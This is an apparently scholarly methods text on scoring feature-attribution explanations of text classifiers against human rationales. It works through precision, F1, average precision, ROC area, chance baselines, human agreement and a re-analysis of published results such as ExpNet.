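Converting phrases into sentences also makes chance hits more likely. The film reviews average 37 sentences, so if 8.7 marked phrases all lie in different sentences, about 24% of the sentences are gold. Under the original training marks, 9.35% of the tokens are gold.

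Sentence scores have the same limit on recall as token scores. Every MultiRC rationale has at least two sentences, so a model that selects only one can't have full recall. Judging by the number of sentences in the training rationales, its highest possible F1 is about 0.6. Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model, trained with human rationales, reached an F1 of 0.461, with a precision of 0.743 and a recall of 0.335. A version that could select two sentences had a lower precision, 0.658, but a higher F1, 0.514.

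*FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) numbers the sentences of a text and trains a language model to output the label and the numbers of the supporting sentences. The paper reports an F1 based on exact sentence matches alongside token F1 and IOU F1. The exact-match score and IOU F1 are very similar for its models, as expected when predicted and human rationales both consist of whole sentences. The IOU of any pair is then 1 if they are the same sentence and 0 otherwise, so the 0.5 threshold hardly matters. On the film reviews, the models improve token F1 by 33.7 percentage points over earlier models, but *FiD-Ex* too converted the phrase marks into sentences, so its scores aren't directly comparable with ERASER's.

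### The pointing game

The pointing game uses only the token with the highest attribution, so there is no k to choose, and a long marked passage doesn't lower the score. Against a human rationale, it is the same as precision at k = 1. A's top token is "unfunny" and B's is "bored", so both get a hit on the film review. A random token would be a hit with probability 0.25, the gold share.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, ran the pointing game without human rationales. They split test documents into sentences, shuffled them, and joined ten at a time into hybrid documents. Each sentence kept the label of its original document. A classifier then labelled the hybrid document, and an attribution method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a sentence with the predicted label.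 They discarded hybrids in which no sentence had the predicted label.

They trained five networks on Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and five on posts from 20 newsgroups on different topics. For comparison, they also tested the methods on 188 newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the five networks for selected methods.

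| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Human-marked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 | 0.76–0.85 |
| LRP | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 | 0.14–0.80 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 | 0.07–0.74 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.06–0.09 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that samples short runs of words instead of deleting words at random. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The length of the gradient doesn't show whether a word is evidence for or against a label, which probably explains why it did no better on Yelp than choosing a word at random.

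A random word scores well on Yelp because there are only two labels, and the classifier usually predicts the label that most of the ten sentences have. An accuracy of 0.70 is therefore close to useless on Yelp but would be good on the newsgroups.

The test assumes that, on average, the strongest evidence for a label lies in a sentence from a document with that label. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a positive review can contain a negative sentence and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. If a positive review includes "the soup was cold" and the classifier labels the hybrid negative, an attribution that correctly points to "cold" doesn't count as a hit. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute accuracies too literally, but consider comparisons between methods valid. That seems reasonable if the mislabelled sentences affect all methods about equally.

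Automatic labels also avoid the problem that human annotators may not mark words the classifier uses. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. LRP highlighted it in one post, but the human annotator hadn't marked it. In a hybrid document, the name would count as a hit if it came from an electronics post.

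But a single token is little evidence for judging an explanation. Poerner and colleagues show two explanations of the same hybrid review that both get a hit, although one concentrates on fewer words and looks cleaner. Which method scores best also depends on the task. In a second experiment, the classifier predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should have been the verb's subject. LRP found the subject in 86–91% of correct predictions, while LIMSSE found it in 62–67%, no better than always choosing the last word before the verb.

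### Phrases as units

Phrases are a compromise between tokens and sentences. In their 2024 follow-up, Kamp and colleagues used a parser to divide the e-SNLI texts into non-overlapping phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. The texts averaged 24.4 tokens and 15.3 phrases, or about 1.6 tokens per phrase.

Their motivation was that two methods can select different tokens from the same phrase. They looked at noun phrases consisting of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", that several methods had selected. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of 1,963 cases. In 899 of those, gradient-times-input selected the determiner. Token scoring counts these as disagreements, but a reader might consider them the same explanation.

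With dynamic k, the average agreement between methods was 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases. The minimum score is 0.5, so these averages correspond to average IOUs of 0.22 and 0.38. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so agreement exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of phrases. The chance levels assume four selected tokens, but dynamic k often selected more. For Integrated Gradients, it raised the number of selected phrases from 3.7 to 6.9, which makes agreement easier. Their shuffling test accounts for this. A method's agreement with its own shuffled scores averages about 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases, which leaves an advantage of only about 0.03 in both cases, so the extra benefit of phrases is doubtful. With the corrected threshold, all six methods passed the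 test on phrases too, so the agreement isn't just chance.

The methods agreed with people about as much on phrases as on tokens. Kamp and colleagues suggest that agreement may already have reached its maximum at the token level, with methods and people choosing entirely different parts of the text. If so, larger units can increase agreement only if they are large enough to contain both choices.

Phrase scoring is too lenient when the choice of word within a phrase matters. In "a tedious mess", selecting "a" would count as much as selecting "tedious", though only "tedious" explains why the review is negative. Kamp and colleagues think the leniency is fair for e-SNLI, where the label rarely depends on a single word, but warn that choosing a modifier instead of the main noun can make a big difference in other tasks.

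The rule that one token is enough is riskier for larger units. If an evaluator applied it to sentences, A would select only the third sentence of the film review and have an F1 of 1. If B's ten stray tokens fell across all three other sentences, B would select the whole review and have an F1 of 0.40. An explainer could get the same score by selecting only the full stop at the end of each sentence.

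## Measures that use the whole ranking

The pointing game avoids choosing k by using only the top token. Average precision and the area under the ROC curve avoid it by using the position of every marked token in the ranking. But random scores do much better on some datasets than on others, and an attribution that finds only the key words still scores lower when annotators mark whole sentences.

### Average precision by hand

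Suppose a classifier labels the ten-token text "The cast is fine, but the plot drags." negative, and an annotator marks "but the plot drags" as the evidence. The table lists the tokens from the highest attribution to the lowest. Each row gives the precision and recall of selecting that token and all the tokens above it.

| Rank | Token | Attribution | Marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
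| 1 | drags | 0.31 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | cast | 0.18 | no | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | plot | 0.15 | yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | but | 0.12 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | is | 0.06 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | , | 0.04 | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | the | 0.03 | yes | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 8 | The | 0.02 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | . | 0.01 | no | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | fine | −0.20 | no | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for all ten rows. F1 uses one point on this curve, while the area under the curve (AUPRC) summarises all the points.

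Average precision is the usual way to compute that area. Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu (2004), in *Expected Average Precision*, define it for search results as the sum of the precisions at the relevant documents, divided by the number of relevant documents. For a text with g marked tokens, let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th marked token from the top. Then

Average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + g/r_g) / g

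The marked tokens here have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the average precision is

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.75

Some papers instead multiply the precision at each rank by the increase in recall there and add up the products. The result is the same, because recall rises by 1/g at each marked token and doesn't change at other tokens.

AUPRC can differ slightly from average precision. Joining the points of the curve with straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at a recall of 0, gives an area of 0.71 instead of 0.75. Papers that report AUPRC should therefore state how it was computed.

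Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all texts in a dataset. In *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021) score each text separately because attributions from different texts aren't necessarily comparable. They leave out texts in which all or none of the words are marked.

Ranking measures still need a rule for negative attributions. Sorting by absolute value would move "fine" up to second place and lower the average precision from 0.75 to 0.65. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) uses absolute values for methods with signed scores.

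### ROC area and recall at k

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), the share of unmarked tokens that the selection includes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked token ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one marked and one unmarked token, and the marked token ranks higher in 19 of them, so the ROC area is 19/24, or 0.79.

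Recall at k is the share of the marked tokens that rank in the top k. Fomicheva and colleagues set k to the number of marked words in each text, which makes recall equal to precision and F1. In the example, three of the four marked tokens rank in the top four, so the score is 0.75. Papers often report recall at k alongside the two areas, but it depends on a single cut-off and ignores the order of tokens on either side.

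Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking than ROC area does. Swapping "plot" and "cast", which corrects a mistake near the top, raises average precision by 0.083. Swapping "the" and the comma, which corrects one lower down, raises it by only 0.024. Either swap raises ROC area by 1/24, or 0.042. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that correcting a neighbouring pair in the wrong order improves ROC area by the same amount whichever pair it is, but improves AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

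### What random scores get

If the scores are random, a marked token is as likely to rank above an unmarked token as below it. The expected area under the ROC curve is therefore 0.5, whatever share of the tokens is marked.

The chance level of AUPRC depends on the gold share. A random selection of any size has an expected precision equal to the gold share, so the precision-recall curve for random scores is roughly flat at that value. With a gold share of 0.25, random scores get an AUPRC of about 0.25.

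For short texts, the average precision expected by chance is higher than the share of relevant items. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) lists all ten ways to rank five documents of which two are relevant. Their average precision has a mean of 0.593, although the share of relevant documents is 0.40. For ten items with four relevant, as in the example above, the expected value is 0.529. An average precision of 0.75 is therefore 0.22 above chance, not the 0.35 that the share of relevant items would suggest.

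The expected value also has a short formula. A token at rank r is marked with probability g/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. If it is marked, it counts itself plus, on average, (r − 1)(g − 1)/(n − 1) marked tokens above it. Dividing by r gives the expected precision at that rank. Summing over all ranks and dividing by g gives

Expected average precision = [H + (g − 1)(n − H)/(n − 1)] / n

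where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This reproduces both of Bestgen's values. For the 100-token film review with 25 marked tokens, it gives 0.28 instead of 0.25. Bestgen found that the difference from the simple share falls below 0.01 once there are at least 600 items. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives chance levels for different ways of joining the points of the curve.

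### Checking the chance level in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues report the AUPRC of random scores for each ERASER dataset, averaged over ten runs. The table compares these figures with the gold share and with the value the formula gives for a text of average length.

| Dataset | Gold share | Expected for random scores | Reported for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
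| BoolQ | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| Movie reviews | 0.094 | 0.10 | 0.259 |
| MultiRC | 0.174 | 0.19 | 0.186 |
| FEVER | 0.200 | 0.21 | 0.244 |
| CoS-E | 0.266 | 0.35 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.273 | 0.39 | 0.357 |

The gold shares come from the training data, so small differences are unsurprising. Five of the seven datasets fit reasonably well. The film reviews don't, probably partly because annotators marked the test reviews exhaustively. In the exhaustively marked validation reviews, the gold share is 19.10%, about twice the share in the training data.

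CoS-E's short texts raise the expected AUPRC for random attributions to about 0.35, but the reported figure is 0.594. Anyone who uses AUPRC on CoS-E should recompute the random score from the masks they use.

Chance levels differ so much between datasets that an AUPRC means little without them. A score of 0.24 would be about 17 times the chance level on Evidence Inference, clearly above chance on MultiRC, and slightly below chance on FEVER.

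Fomicheva and colleagues' results show how this can reverse a comparison. They trained models to predict the overall quality of machine translations, then tested whether the attributions picked out the words that translators had corrected. These are their results for attention:

| Translation from | ROC area: attention | ROC area: random | Average precision: attention | Average precision: random |
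|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Estonian | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Nepalese | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Attention beats random scores by 0.25 in average precision on translations from Romanian, but by only 0.07 on translations from Nepalese. Its average precision is highest on Nepalese, but translators corrected about two thirds of the words there, so even random scores get 0.75.

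### Mean average precision across three datasets

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used mean average precision (MAP) to measure agreement with human rationales. They tested gradient-based methods, LIME, a sampling version of Shapley values, and occlusion, which replaces one token at a time and records the change in output. They used three types of network on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They computed each attribution for the correct label, even if the classifier had predicted another.

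For BERT, gradient-times-input had the highest MAP on all three datasets when they combined the values for each token by taking the length of the vector:

| Dataset | Gold share | MAP of random scores | Best MAP | Gain as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 19% | 0.297 | 0.624 | 47% |
| Film reviews | 7% | 0.079 | 0.193 | 12% |
| Tweets | 49% | 0.573 | 0.774 | 47% |

The last column is (MAP − random) / (1 − random), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Raw MAP is much higher for tweets than for e-SNLI, but the gains over chance are about equal on this scale. The method does poorly on the film reviews, although its MAP there is more than twice the random score.

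How the researchers combined the values also mattered a lot. Averaging them instead of taking the vector's length lowered the gradient-times-input score on e-SNLI from 0.624 to 0.356. Much of this drop is probably because positive and negative values cancel out when averaged. When all three gradient-based methods used the length, their scores were within 0.01 of one another.

Atanasova and colleagues left datasets with sentence-level rationales to future work, so their results can't show how well MAP works when people mark whole sentences.

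### Average precision or ROC area for sparse rationales

Fomicheva and colleagues added average precision to their evaluation because ROC area can be overly optimistic when one class is much larger than the other. Ferreira and colleagues gave the same reason and noted that human rationales may cover only a small part of a text.

The ROC area can be high even when the top-ranked tokens include no marked evidence. An average Evidence Inference article has 4,761 tokens, of which 64 are marked. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attribution ranks 470 unmarked tokens first, then all 64 marked ones, then the rest. The marked tokens still rank above 90% of the unmarked ones, so the ROC area is 0.90, but the average precision is only 0.06.

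Real results can also look better than they are. Ferreira and colleagues trained a classifier on short film-review snippets and tested it on full reviews. Its attention weights had a ROC area of 70.0% and an average precision of 27.7%. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, had a ROC area of 49.6%, almost exactly chance, and an average precision of 18.5%. Chance-level average precision is therefore probably close to 18.5%, which would put the 27.7% only about 9 points above chance.

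One model can also score higher than another on one of these measures and lower on the other. When Ferreira and colleagues trained a classifier whose attention had to match human rationales closely, average precision on the full reviews rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. ROC area fell from 70.0% to 68.8%, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. The new model seems to have put more marked words near the top without improving the ranking as a whole.

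McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often made the claim without a citation or credited it to papers that don't argue for it. They argue that the choice of measure should depend on which mistakes matter in use, not on how rare the positive items are.

Average precision is preferable to ROC area for highlights because people look at the highest-scoring words, so mistakes at the top of the ranking do more harm than mistakes further down. ROC area treats all mistakes equally, which is reasonable if nobody knows how the attributions will be used, and it has the advantage of a fixed chance level.

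### Whole sentences still lower the score

Ranking measures don't solve the granularity problem. Suppose an attribution for the 100-token film review ranks five key words of the marked sentence first and orders the other 95 tokens at random. Precision is 1 at each of those five tokens.

The other 20 marked tokens are scattered over ranks 6 to 100. On average they split the 95 places into equal gaps, so the j-th of them has an expected rank of 5 + 96j/21. The precision there is about

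(5 + j) / (5 + 96j/21)

This is 0.63 for the first of the 20, 0.30 for the tenth and 0.26 for the last. The 20 values add up to 6.59, so

Average precision ≈ (5 + 6.59) / 25 = 0.46

(Using expected ranks is a slight simplification. The exact average over all random orders is 0.48.) The ROC area is 0.60. Both scores are far from 1, even though a reader might consider the five highlights excellent, because the attribution doesn't rank "the", "by" and the commas of the marked sentence above the words of the other three sentences.

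Ranking all 11 informative words of the sentence first would still give only about 0.65 by the same calculation. Against the other annotator's four key words, explainer A's ranking has an average precision of 1 because it puts those four words first.

Low scores can have other causes too. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) used average precision on FEVER and on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI. Token attributions often scored below the random baseline, and explanations built from pairs of tokens or phrases agreed better with human rationales.

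### The case for F1

Fomicheva and colleagues say they can't use F1 because attribution methods produce continuous scores and F1 requires a yes or no for each word. But somebody usually has to make that yes-or-no choice before a user sees the explanation. If an interface highlights five words in a 100-word text, the order of the other 95 doesn't affect what the user sees.

The order of the tokens below the top five can change average precision a lot. If the film review's five key words stay at the top of the ranking and the other 20 marked tokens come next, average precision is 1. If those 20 come last, it is 0.33. The user sees the same five highlights in both cases, and their F1 is 0.33.

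A single summary score can also hide a difference that matters to users. If the marked tokens are spread evenly between the cut-offs listed earlier, explainers A and B have average precisions of about 0.53 and 0.56. Although these scores are close, A is clearly better for a display of five words and B for one of 25.

Sun and colleagues point out that people can process only a limited amount of information at once, so explanations need to be easy to take in. Long displays make this harder. For a product that shows a fixed number of highlights, precision and F1 at that number are therefore more relevant than average precision. Average precision makes more sense when researchers compare methods before anyone has chosen a display, or when the interface shades every word by its score.

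Average precision at k is a compromise that rewards a good order within the top k and ignores everything below. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (2025) derives its chance level, which is the expected value for random rankings, and the variance around it. The variance helps researchers judge whether luck could explain a score above chance. But average precision at k again requires researchers to choose k.

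## Baselines, human ceilings and averaging

Ranking measures have merits, but most papers still report F1. A token F1 of 0.45 for an attribution method could be excellent, or no better than the score from highlighting every word. To interpret it, readers need to know how the researchers combined scores across texts, which texts they left out, what trivial methods score, and how well human annotators agree with one another.

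### Pooled counts and per-text averages

Researchers commonly compute one F1 for a whole dataset in two ways. They can add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all texts and compute F1 once, which gives the pooled or micro F1, or they can compute F1 for each text and average the results. For example, an explainer might select five tokens in each of two texts, where the annotator marked a 25-token sentence in the first and four key words in the second.

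| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 5 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Second text | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Pooled counts | 9 | 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Average of the two texts | | | | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The pooled F1 is lower because the first text counts for more. A text's F1 is 2TP / (k + g), where k is the number of selected tokens and g the number of marked ones, so

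Pooled F1 = sum of (k + g) × F1 / sum of (k + g)

with both sums running over all texts. Pooled F1 is therefore a weighted average of the per-text scores. The first text has a weight of 30 and the second a weight of 9.

Averaging F1 over texts makes more sense if people will read one explanation at a time, because it gives short and long posts equal weight. Pooling tokens across texts gives steadier results when rationales are very short, because a single word can change the F1 of a text with one marked word from 0 to 1. The two methods can give different scores for the same highlights, such as 0.46 when pooled and 0.61 when averaged.

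A third method averages precision and recall first and then takes their harmonic mean. Here that gives 2 × 0.90 × 0.60 / 1.50, or 0.72. The result is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, because good precision in one text can make up for poor precision in another. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) studied the same two formulas for averages over classes and found that the results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. The difference is close to 0.5 if, for example, one text has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0, and another has the reverse. Both F1 scores are then near 0, but the averages of precision and recall are both about 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean.

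Papers use "macro F1" for both the average of F1 scores and the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several papers that use the harmonic mean. Lipton and colleagues use "macro F1" for an average over labels and call an average over texts "per instance F1". Because the name is ambiguous, a paper should give the formula.

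### Texts without a rationale

The average can change a lot depending on how we score texts in which nobody marked anything. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to find the characters that make a post toxic. Crowd workers had judged every post toxic, but *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports that 485 of the 7,939 training posts (6%) have no toxic span. The test posts have 0.92 marked spans on average, so at least 8% have none.

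The organisers computed F1 for each post and averaged the results. If a post had no marked characters, a system got an F1 of 1 for selecting nothing and 0 for selecting anything. This rule is sensible, but it is harsh on attributions with a fixed top-k, which always select something and so score 0 on all these posts. Their average on the test data can't exceed 0.92, however good the ranking is. With pooled counts, an empty rationale lowers the score less, since it only adds k false positives.

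The average also depends on how many texts have no rationale. Suppose a method averages 0.60 on texts with a rationale and 0.90 on texts without one. It averages 0.66 overall if 20% of the texts have no rationale and 0.78 if 60% have none. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) compares datasets with different shares of toxic posts, so it averages toxic and non-toxic posts separately and then takes the mean of the two, which would give 0.75 in both cases here. Reporting both averages would be better still, because finding evidence and recognising that there is none are different tasks.

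### Leaving out the classifier's mistakes

Some researchers score only the texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in *LIME-LLM* to measure how well a method explains valid decisions rather than errors. They test a version of LIME in which a language model replaces words instead of deleting them.

The filter makes sense because annotators mark evidence for the correct label. If a classifier wrongly calls the film review positive, an accurate attribution might highlight "a brilliant cast" and get an F1 of 0, even though the mistake is the classifier's. Atanasova and colleagues instead computed every attribution for the correct label, but for misclassified texts this explains a decision the classifier didn't make.

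The filtered score leaves out the texts the classifier got wrong, which are often the ones where people most need an explanation. The filter also makes comparisons between classifiers uneven. If one classifier labels 95 of 100 texts correctly and another labels 70 correctly, the weaker one may get a higher F1 because its 70 texts have more obvious evidence. Researchers can avoid this by scoring both classifiers only on texts that both got right. Comparisons of attribution methods on a single classifier don't have this problem, because every method explains the same texts.

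### Word lists as a baseline

Marking every token scores 2π / (1 + π), where π is the gold share, and no random selection does better on average. A useful attribution should beat that easily. A list of suspicious words is a harder test, and the toxic-span competition shows how well one can do. These are average F1 scores, in per cent:

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best team | 70.83 |
| Median | 67.58 |
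| Word list built from the training marks | 64.98 |
| Each character marked with a probability of 50% | 12.22 |

The word list contains words that often appear inside marked spans but not outside them. It ignores context, yet it achieves 90% of the best team's gain over random marking. This is less surprising given that most toxic spans in the training data are single words, and that words like "stupid" and "idiot" occur hundreds of times. The best team's result looks excellent against the random baseline, but it is only about 6 points above the word list.

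The way the word list is built also matters. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports an F1 of 0.17 for random words, 0.33 for a ready-made list of hate words, and 0.42 for a method that also marks words with negative sentiment. All three score far below the list built from the training marks, which has the advantage of reflecting what these annotators tend to highlight. An attribution method that has never used human rationales should be compared with the ready-made lists, and a model trained on rationales should be compared with the list built from the training marks.

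### How well people agree

Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling on an explainer's score. In their survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out that people who agree on a label often disagree about the rationale, and expect explainers to agree poorly with people when people agree poorly with one another.

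DeYoung and colleagues measured human agreement for six of the seven ERASER datasets:

| Dataset | F1 | Precision | Recall | Annotators per document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.654 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 2 | 100 |
| MultiRC | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.910 | 2 | 99 |
| Movie reviews | 0.799 | 0.693 | 0.989 | 2 | 96 |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | 0.812 | 0.853 | 3 | 9,807 |
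| FEVER | 0.871 | 0.931 | 0.855 | 2 | 24 |

The F1 scores are averages, so they don't equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside them. For BoolQ, that harmonic mean is 0.684. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents and has an uncertainty of about ±0.08.

The six numbers also don't measure the same thing. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the ERASER team marked a sample themselves and compared their marks with the existing rationales. For BoolQ, the movie reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included that annotator. The second method overstates agreement, because each person's marks help decide the majority.

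The effect can be large. For the film review, Annotator 1 marked exactly the eight tokens that the majority of the three annotators marked, so Annotator 1's F1 against the majority vote is 1.

| Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|
| Annotator 1 with the majority | 1.00 |
| Annotator 2 with the majority | 0.50 |
| Annotator 3 with the majority | 0.60 |
| Annotators 1 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Annotators 1 and 3 | 0.60 |
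| Annotators 2 and 3 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.70 against the majority but only 0.43 between pairs of people.

People who marked tokens at random would still seem to agree with a majority vote that included their own marks. Suppose three people each mark a random quarter of the tokens. Any two of them have an F1 of about 0.25 against each other. But a token that one person marked enters the majority if at least one of the others marked it too, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. Each person therefore has a precision of 0.44 against the majority, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which is meant to correct for chance agreement, would be 0.43 instead of 0.

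With two annotators, a "majority" must be either the union or the intersection of their marks. DeYoung and colleagues seem to have used the intersection for the movie reviews, because recall is 0.989 and each annotator's marks always contain the whole intersection. If so, precision is the fraction of one annotator's marks that the other also made, and comparing the two annotators directly would give an F1 of at most about 0.69, not 0.80.

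Similar agreement figures from different papers may not be comparable. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.61 for toxic spans, and DeYoung and colleagues report 0.62 for BoolQ. The first is agreement between pairs of raters, while the second is each person's agreement with a majority, so agreement was probably better on toxic spans.

Human agreement isn't a strict upper limit either. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports an average overlap (IOU) of 0.35 between annotators on HateXplain, which corresponds to a token F1 of at most about 0.52, yet a model trained on majority-vote rationales reached 0.651. A majority vote removes many individual quirks, so it is easier to predict than one person's marks, and the model's higher score doesn't mean that it understands hate speech better than people do. A fair comparison would score a person and the model against the same merged marks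 from other people.

An explainer that selects only a few words also can't get near the human F1 of 0.87 on FEVER, where people mark whole sentences.

### Working out how much a method selected

For pooled counts, the formula that gave the gold shares behind the *MARE* results can also show how much a method selected when a paper doesn't report it. Rearranged, it becomes

Recall / precision = selected tokens / marked tokens

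If recall divided by precision is 2, the method selected twice as many tokens as people marked. In the two-text example, the pooled scores give 0.31/0.90, or 0.34, which matches the 10 tokens the explainer selected against the 29 that people marked. The averaged scores give 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, nearly twice the true ratio.

### Rereading the ExpNet results

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) is a good case for this formula because it pools its counts and gives precision and recall in an appendix. It introduces ExpNet, a small neural network that predicts from a classifier's attention weights which words people would mark. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 weights from the last layer of BERT, two from each of 12 parallel sets of attention weights. One is the weight from the marker at the start of the text to the token, and the other is the weight from the token to that marker.

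Mihaila used three datasets: HateXplain, SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and CoLA, which contains sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable. ExpNet was trained on the rationales of two datasets and tested on the third, with each dataset serving once as the test set. Mihaila included only the unacceptable sentences from CoLA and the hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. The test also covers only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Mihaila cites ERASER for this filter, although DeYoung and colleagues don't describe one.

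ExpNet had the highest F1 on all three datasets, ahead of twelve attribution methods and a baseline that marks words at random. But ExpNet and the attribution methods used different cut-offs. ExpNet selected every word with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, or the top word if none reached it. The attribution methods selected the k highest-scoring words, with k = 3 for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. The table compares ExpNet with the best attribution method on each dataset. GAE combines attention weights with gradients, and GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last hidden layer.

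| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Selected / marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | ExpNet | 0.285 | 0.660 | 0.398 | 2.3 |
| SST-2 | GAE | 0.391 | 0.316 | 0.350 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | ExpNet | 0.349 | 0.707 | 0.468 | 2.0 |
| CoLA | GradCAM | 0.216 | 0.987 | 0.356 | 4.6 |
| HateXplain | ExpNet | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.473 | 1.0 |
| HateXplain | GradCAM | 0.521 | 0.320 | 0.396 | 0.6 |

On CoLA, five attribution methods have a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.216, as they would if they selected every word. Most CoLA sentences evidently have no more than 15 words, so the top 15 include the whole sentence. The share of words in the gold rationales must then be about 0.216, and selecting every word gives an F1 of 0.432/1.216, or 0.355. All twelve methods have an F1 between 0.323 and 0.356.

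We can therefore learn almost nothing from these scores about how well the methods rank words. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila and colleagues measured rankings on 50 CoLA sentences. SHAP had a ROC area of 0.544, Integrated Gradients 0.540 and LIME only 0.255, where chance is 0.5. But in the ExpNet comparison, the F1 scores of these three methods are within 0.02 of one another. LIME's ROC area is so low that its scores may have had the wrong sign, for instance because they explained the opposite class. Reversing the sign would give an area of 0.745, higher than any method's in that test.

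The choice of k = 15 is also puzzling. Mihaila describes k as the average number of words marked in the training data. But the selections contain at most 15 words, have a precision of 0.216 and include every marked word, so the test rationales average at most 3.2 words, less than a quarter of k.

**SST-2.** The mismatch is reversed here. ExpNet selected 2.3 times as many words as people marked, and GAE selected 0.8 times as many. An extra word would raise GAE's expected F1 if the word's chance of being marked was above 0.175, half of GAE's current score. People had marked 39% of the words GAE selected, so its next few choices would probably have raised its score. GAE would have matched ExpNet's F1 with the same number of words if 23% of the extra words had been marked.

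On HateXplain, ExpNet selected about as many words as people marked, while the attribution methods selected between half and three quarters as many. GradCAM had higher precision than ExpNet, with 52% of its selected words also marked by people. If it had selected as many words as ExpNet, it would have matched ExpNet's F1 if people had marked 39% of the extra words. The published scores can't be used to tell whether that is realistic.

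The random baseline doesn't help much. Its row in the appendix lists an F1 of 0.258 for SST-2 with a precision of 0.387 and a recall of 0.293, which is impossible because F1 always lies between precision and recall. If the row instead lists the three F1 scores, then the three precisions, then the three recalls, each F1 fits its precision and recall and matches the main results.

Even in that order, the CoLA numbers are wrong for this comparison. Random marking should have a precision close to the gold share of 0.216, but the row's precision is 0.388. The row's F1 of 0.387 also exceeds 0.355, the most that random marking can score on average. Mihaila may have computed the row from different masks. The score for marking every word is a safer baseline, and ExpNet clearly beats it on CoLA. On SST-2, ExpNet beats it only if people marked less than about 25% of the words. GAE's results imply at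 most 3.7 marked words per sentence, so the share would be low enough if sentences average more than 15 words. Film-review sentences are probably that long, but the paper should have reported the gold share.

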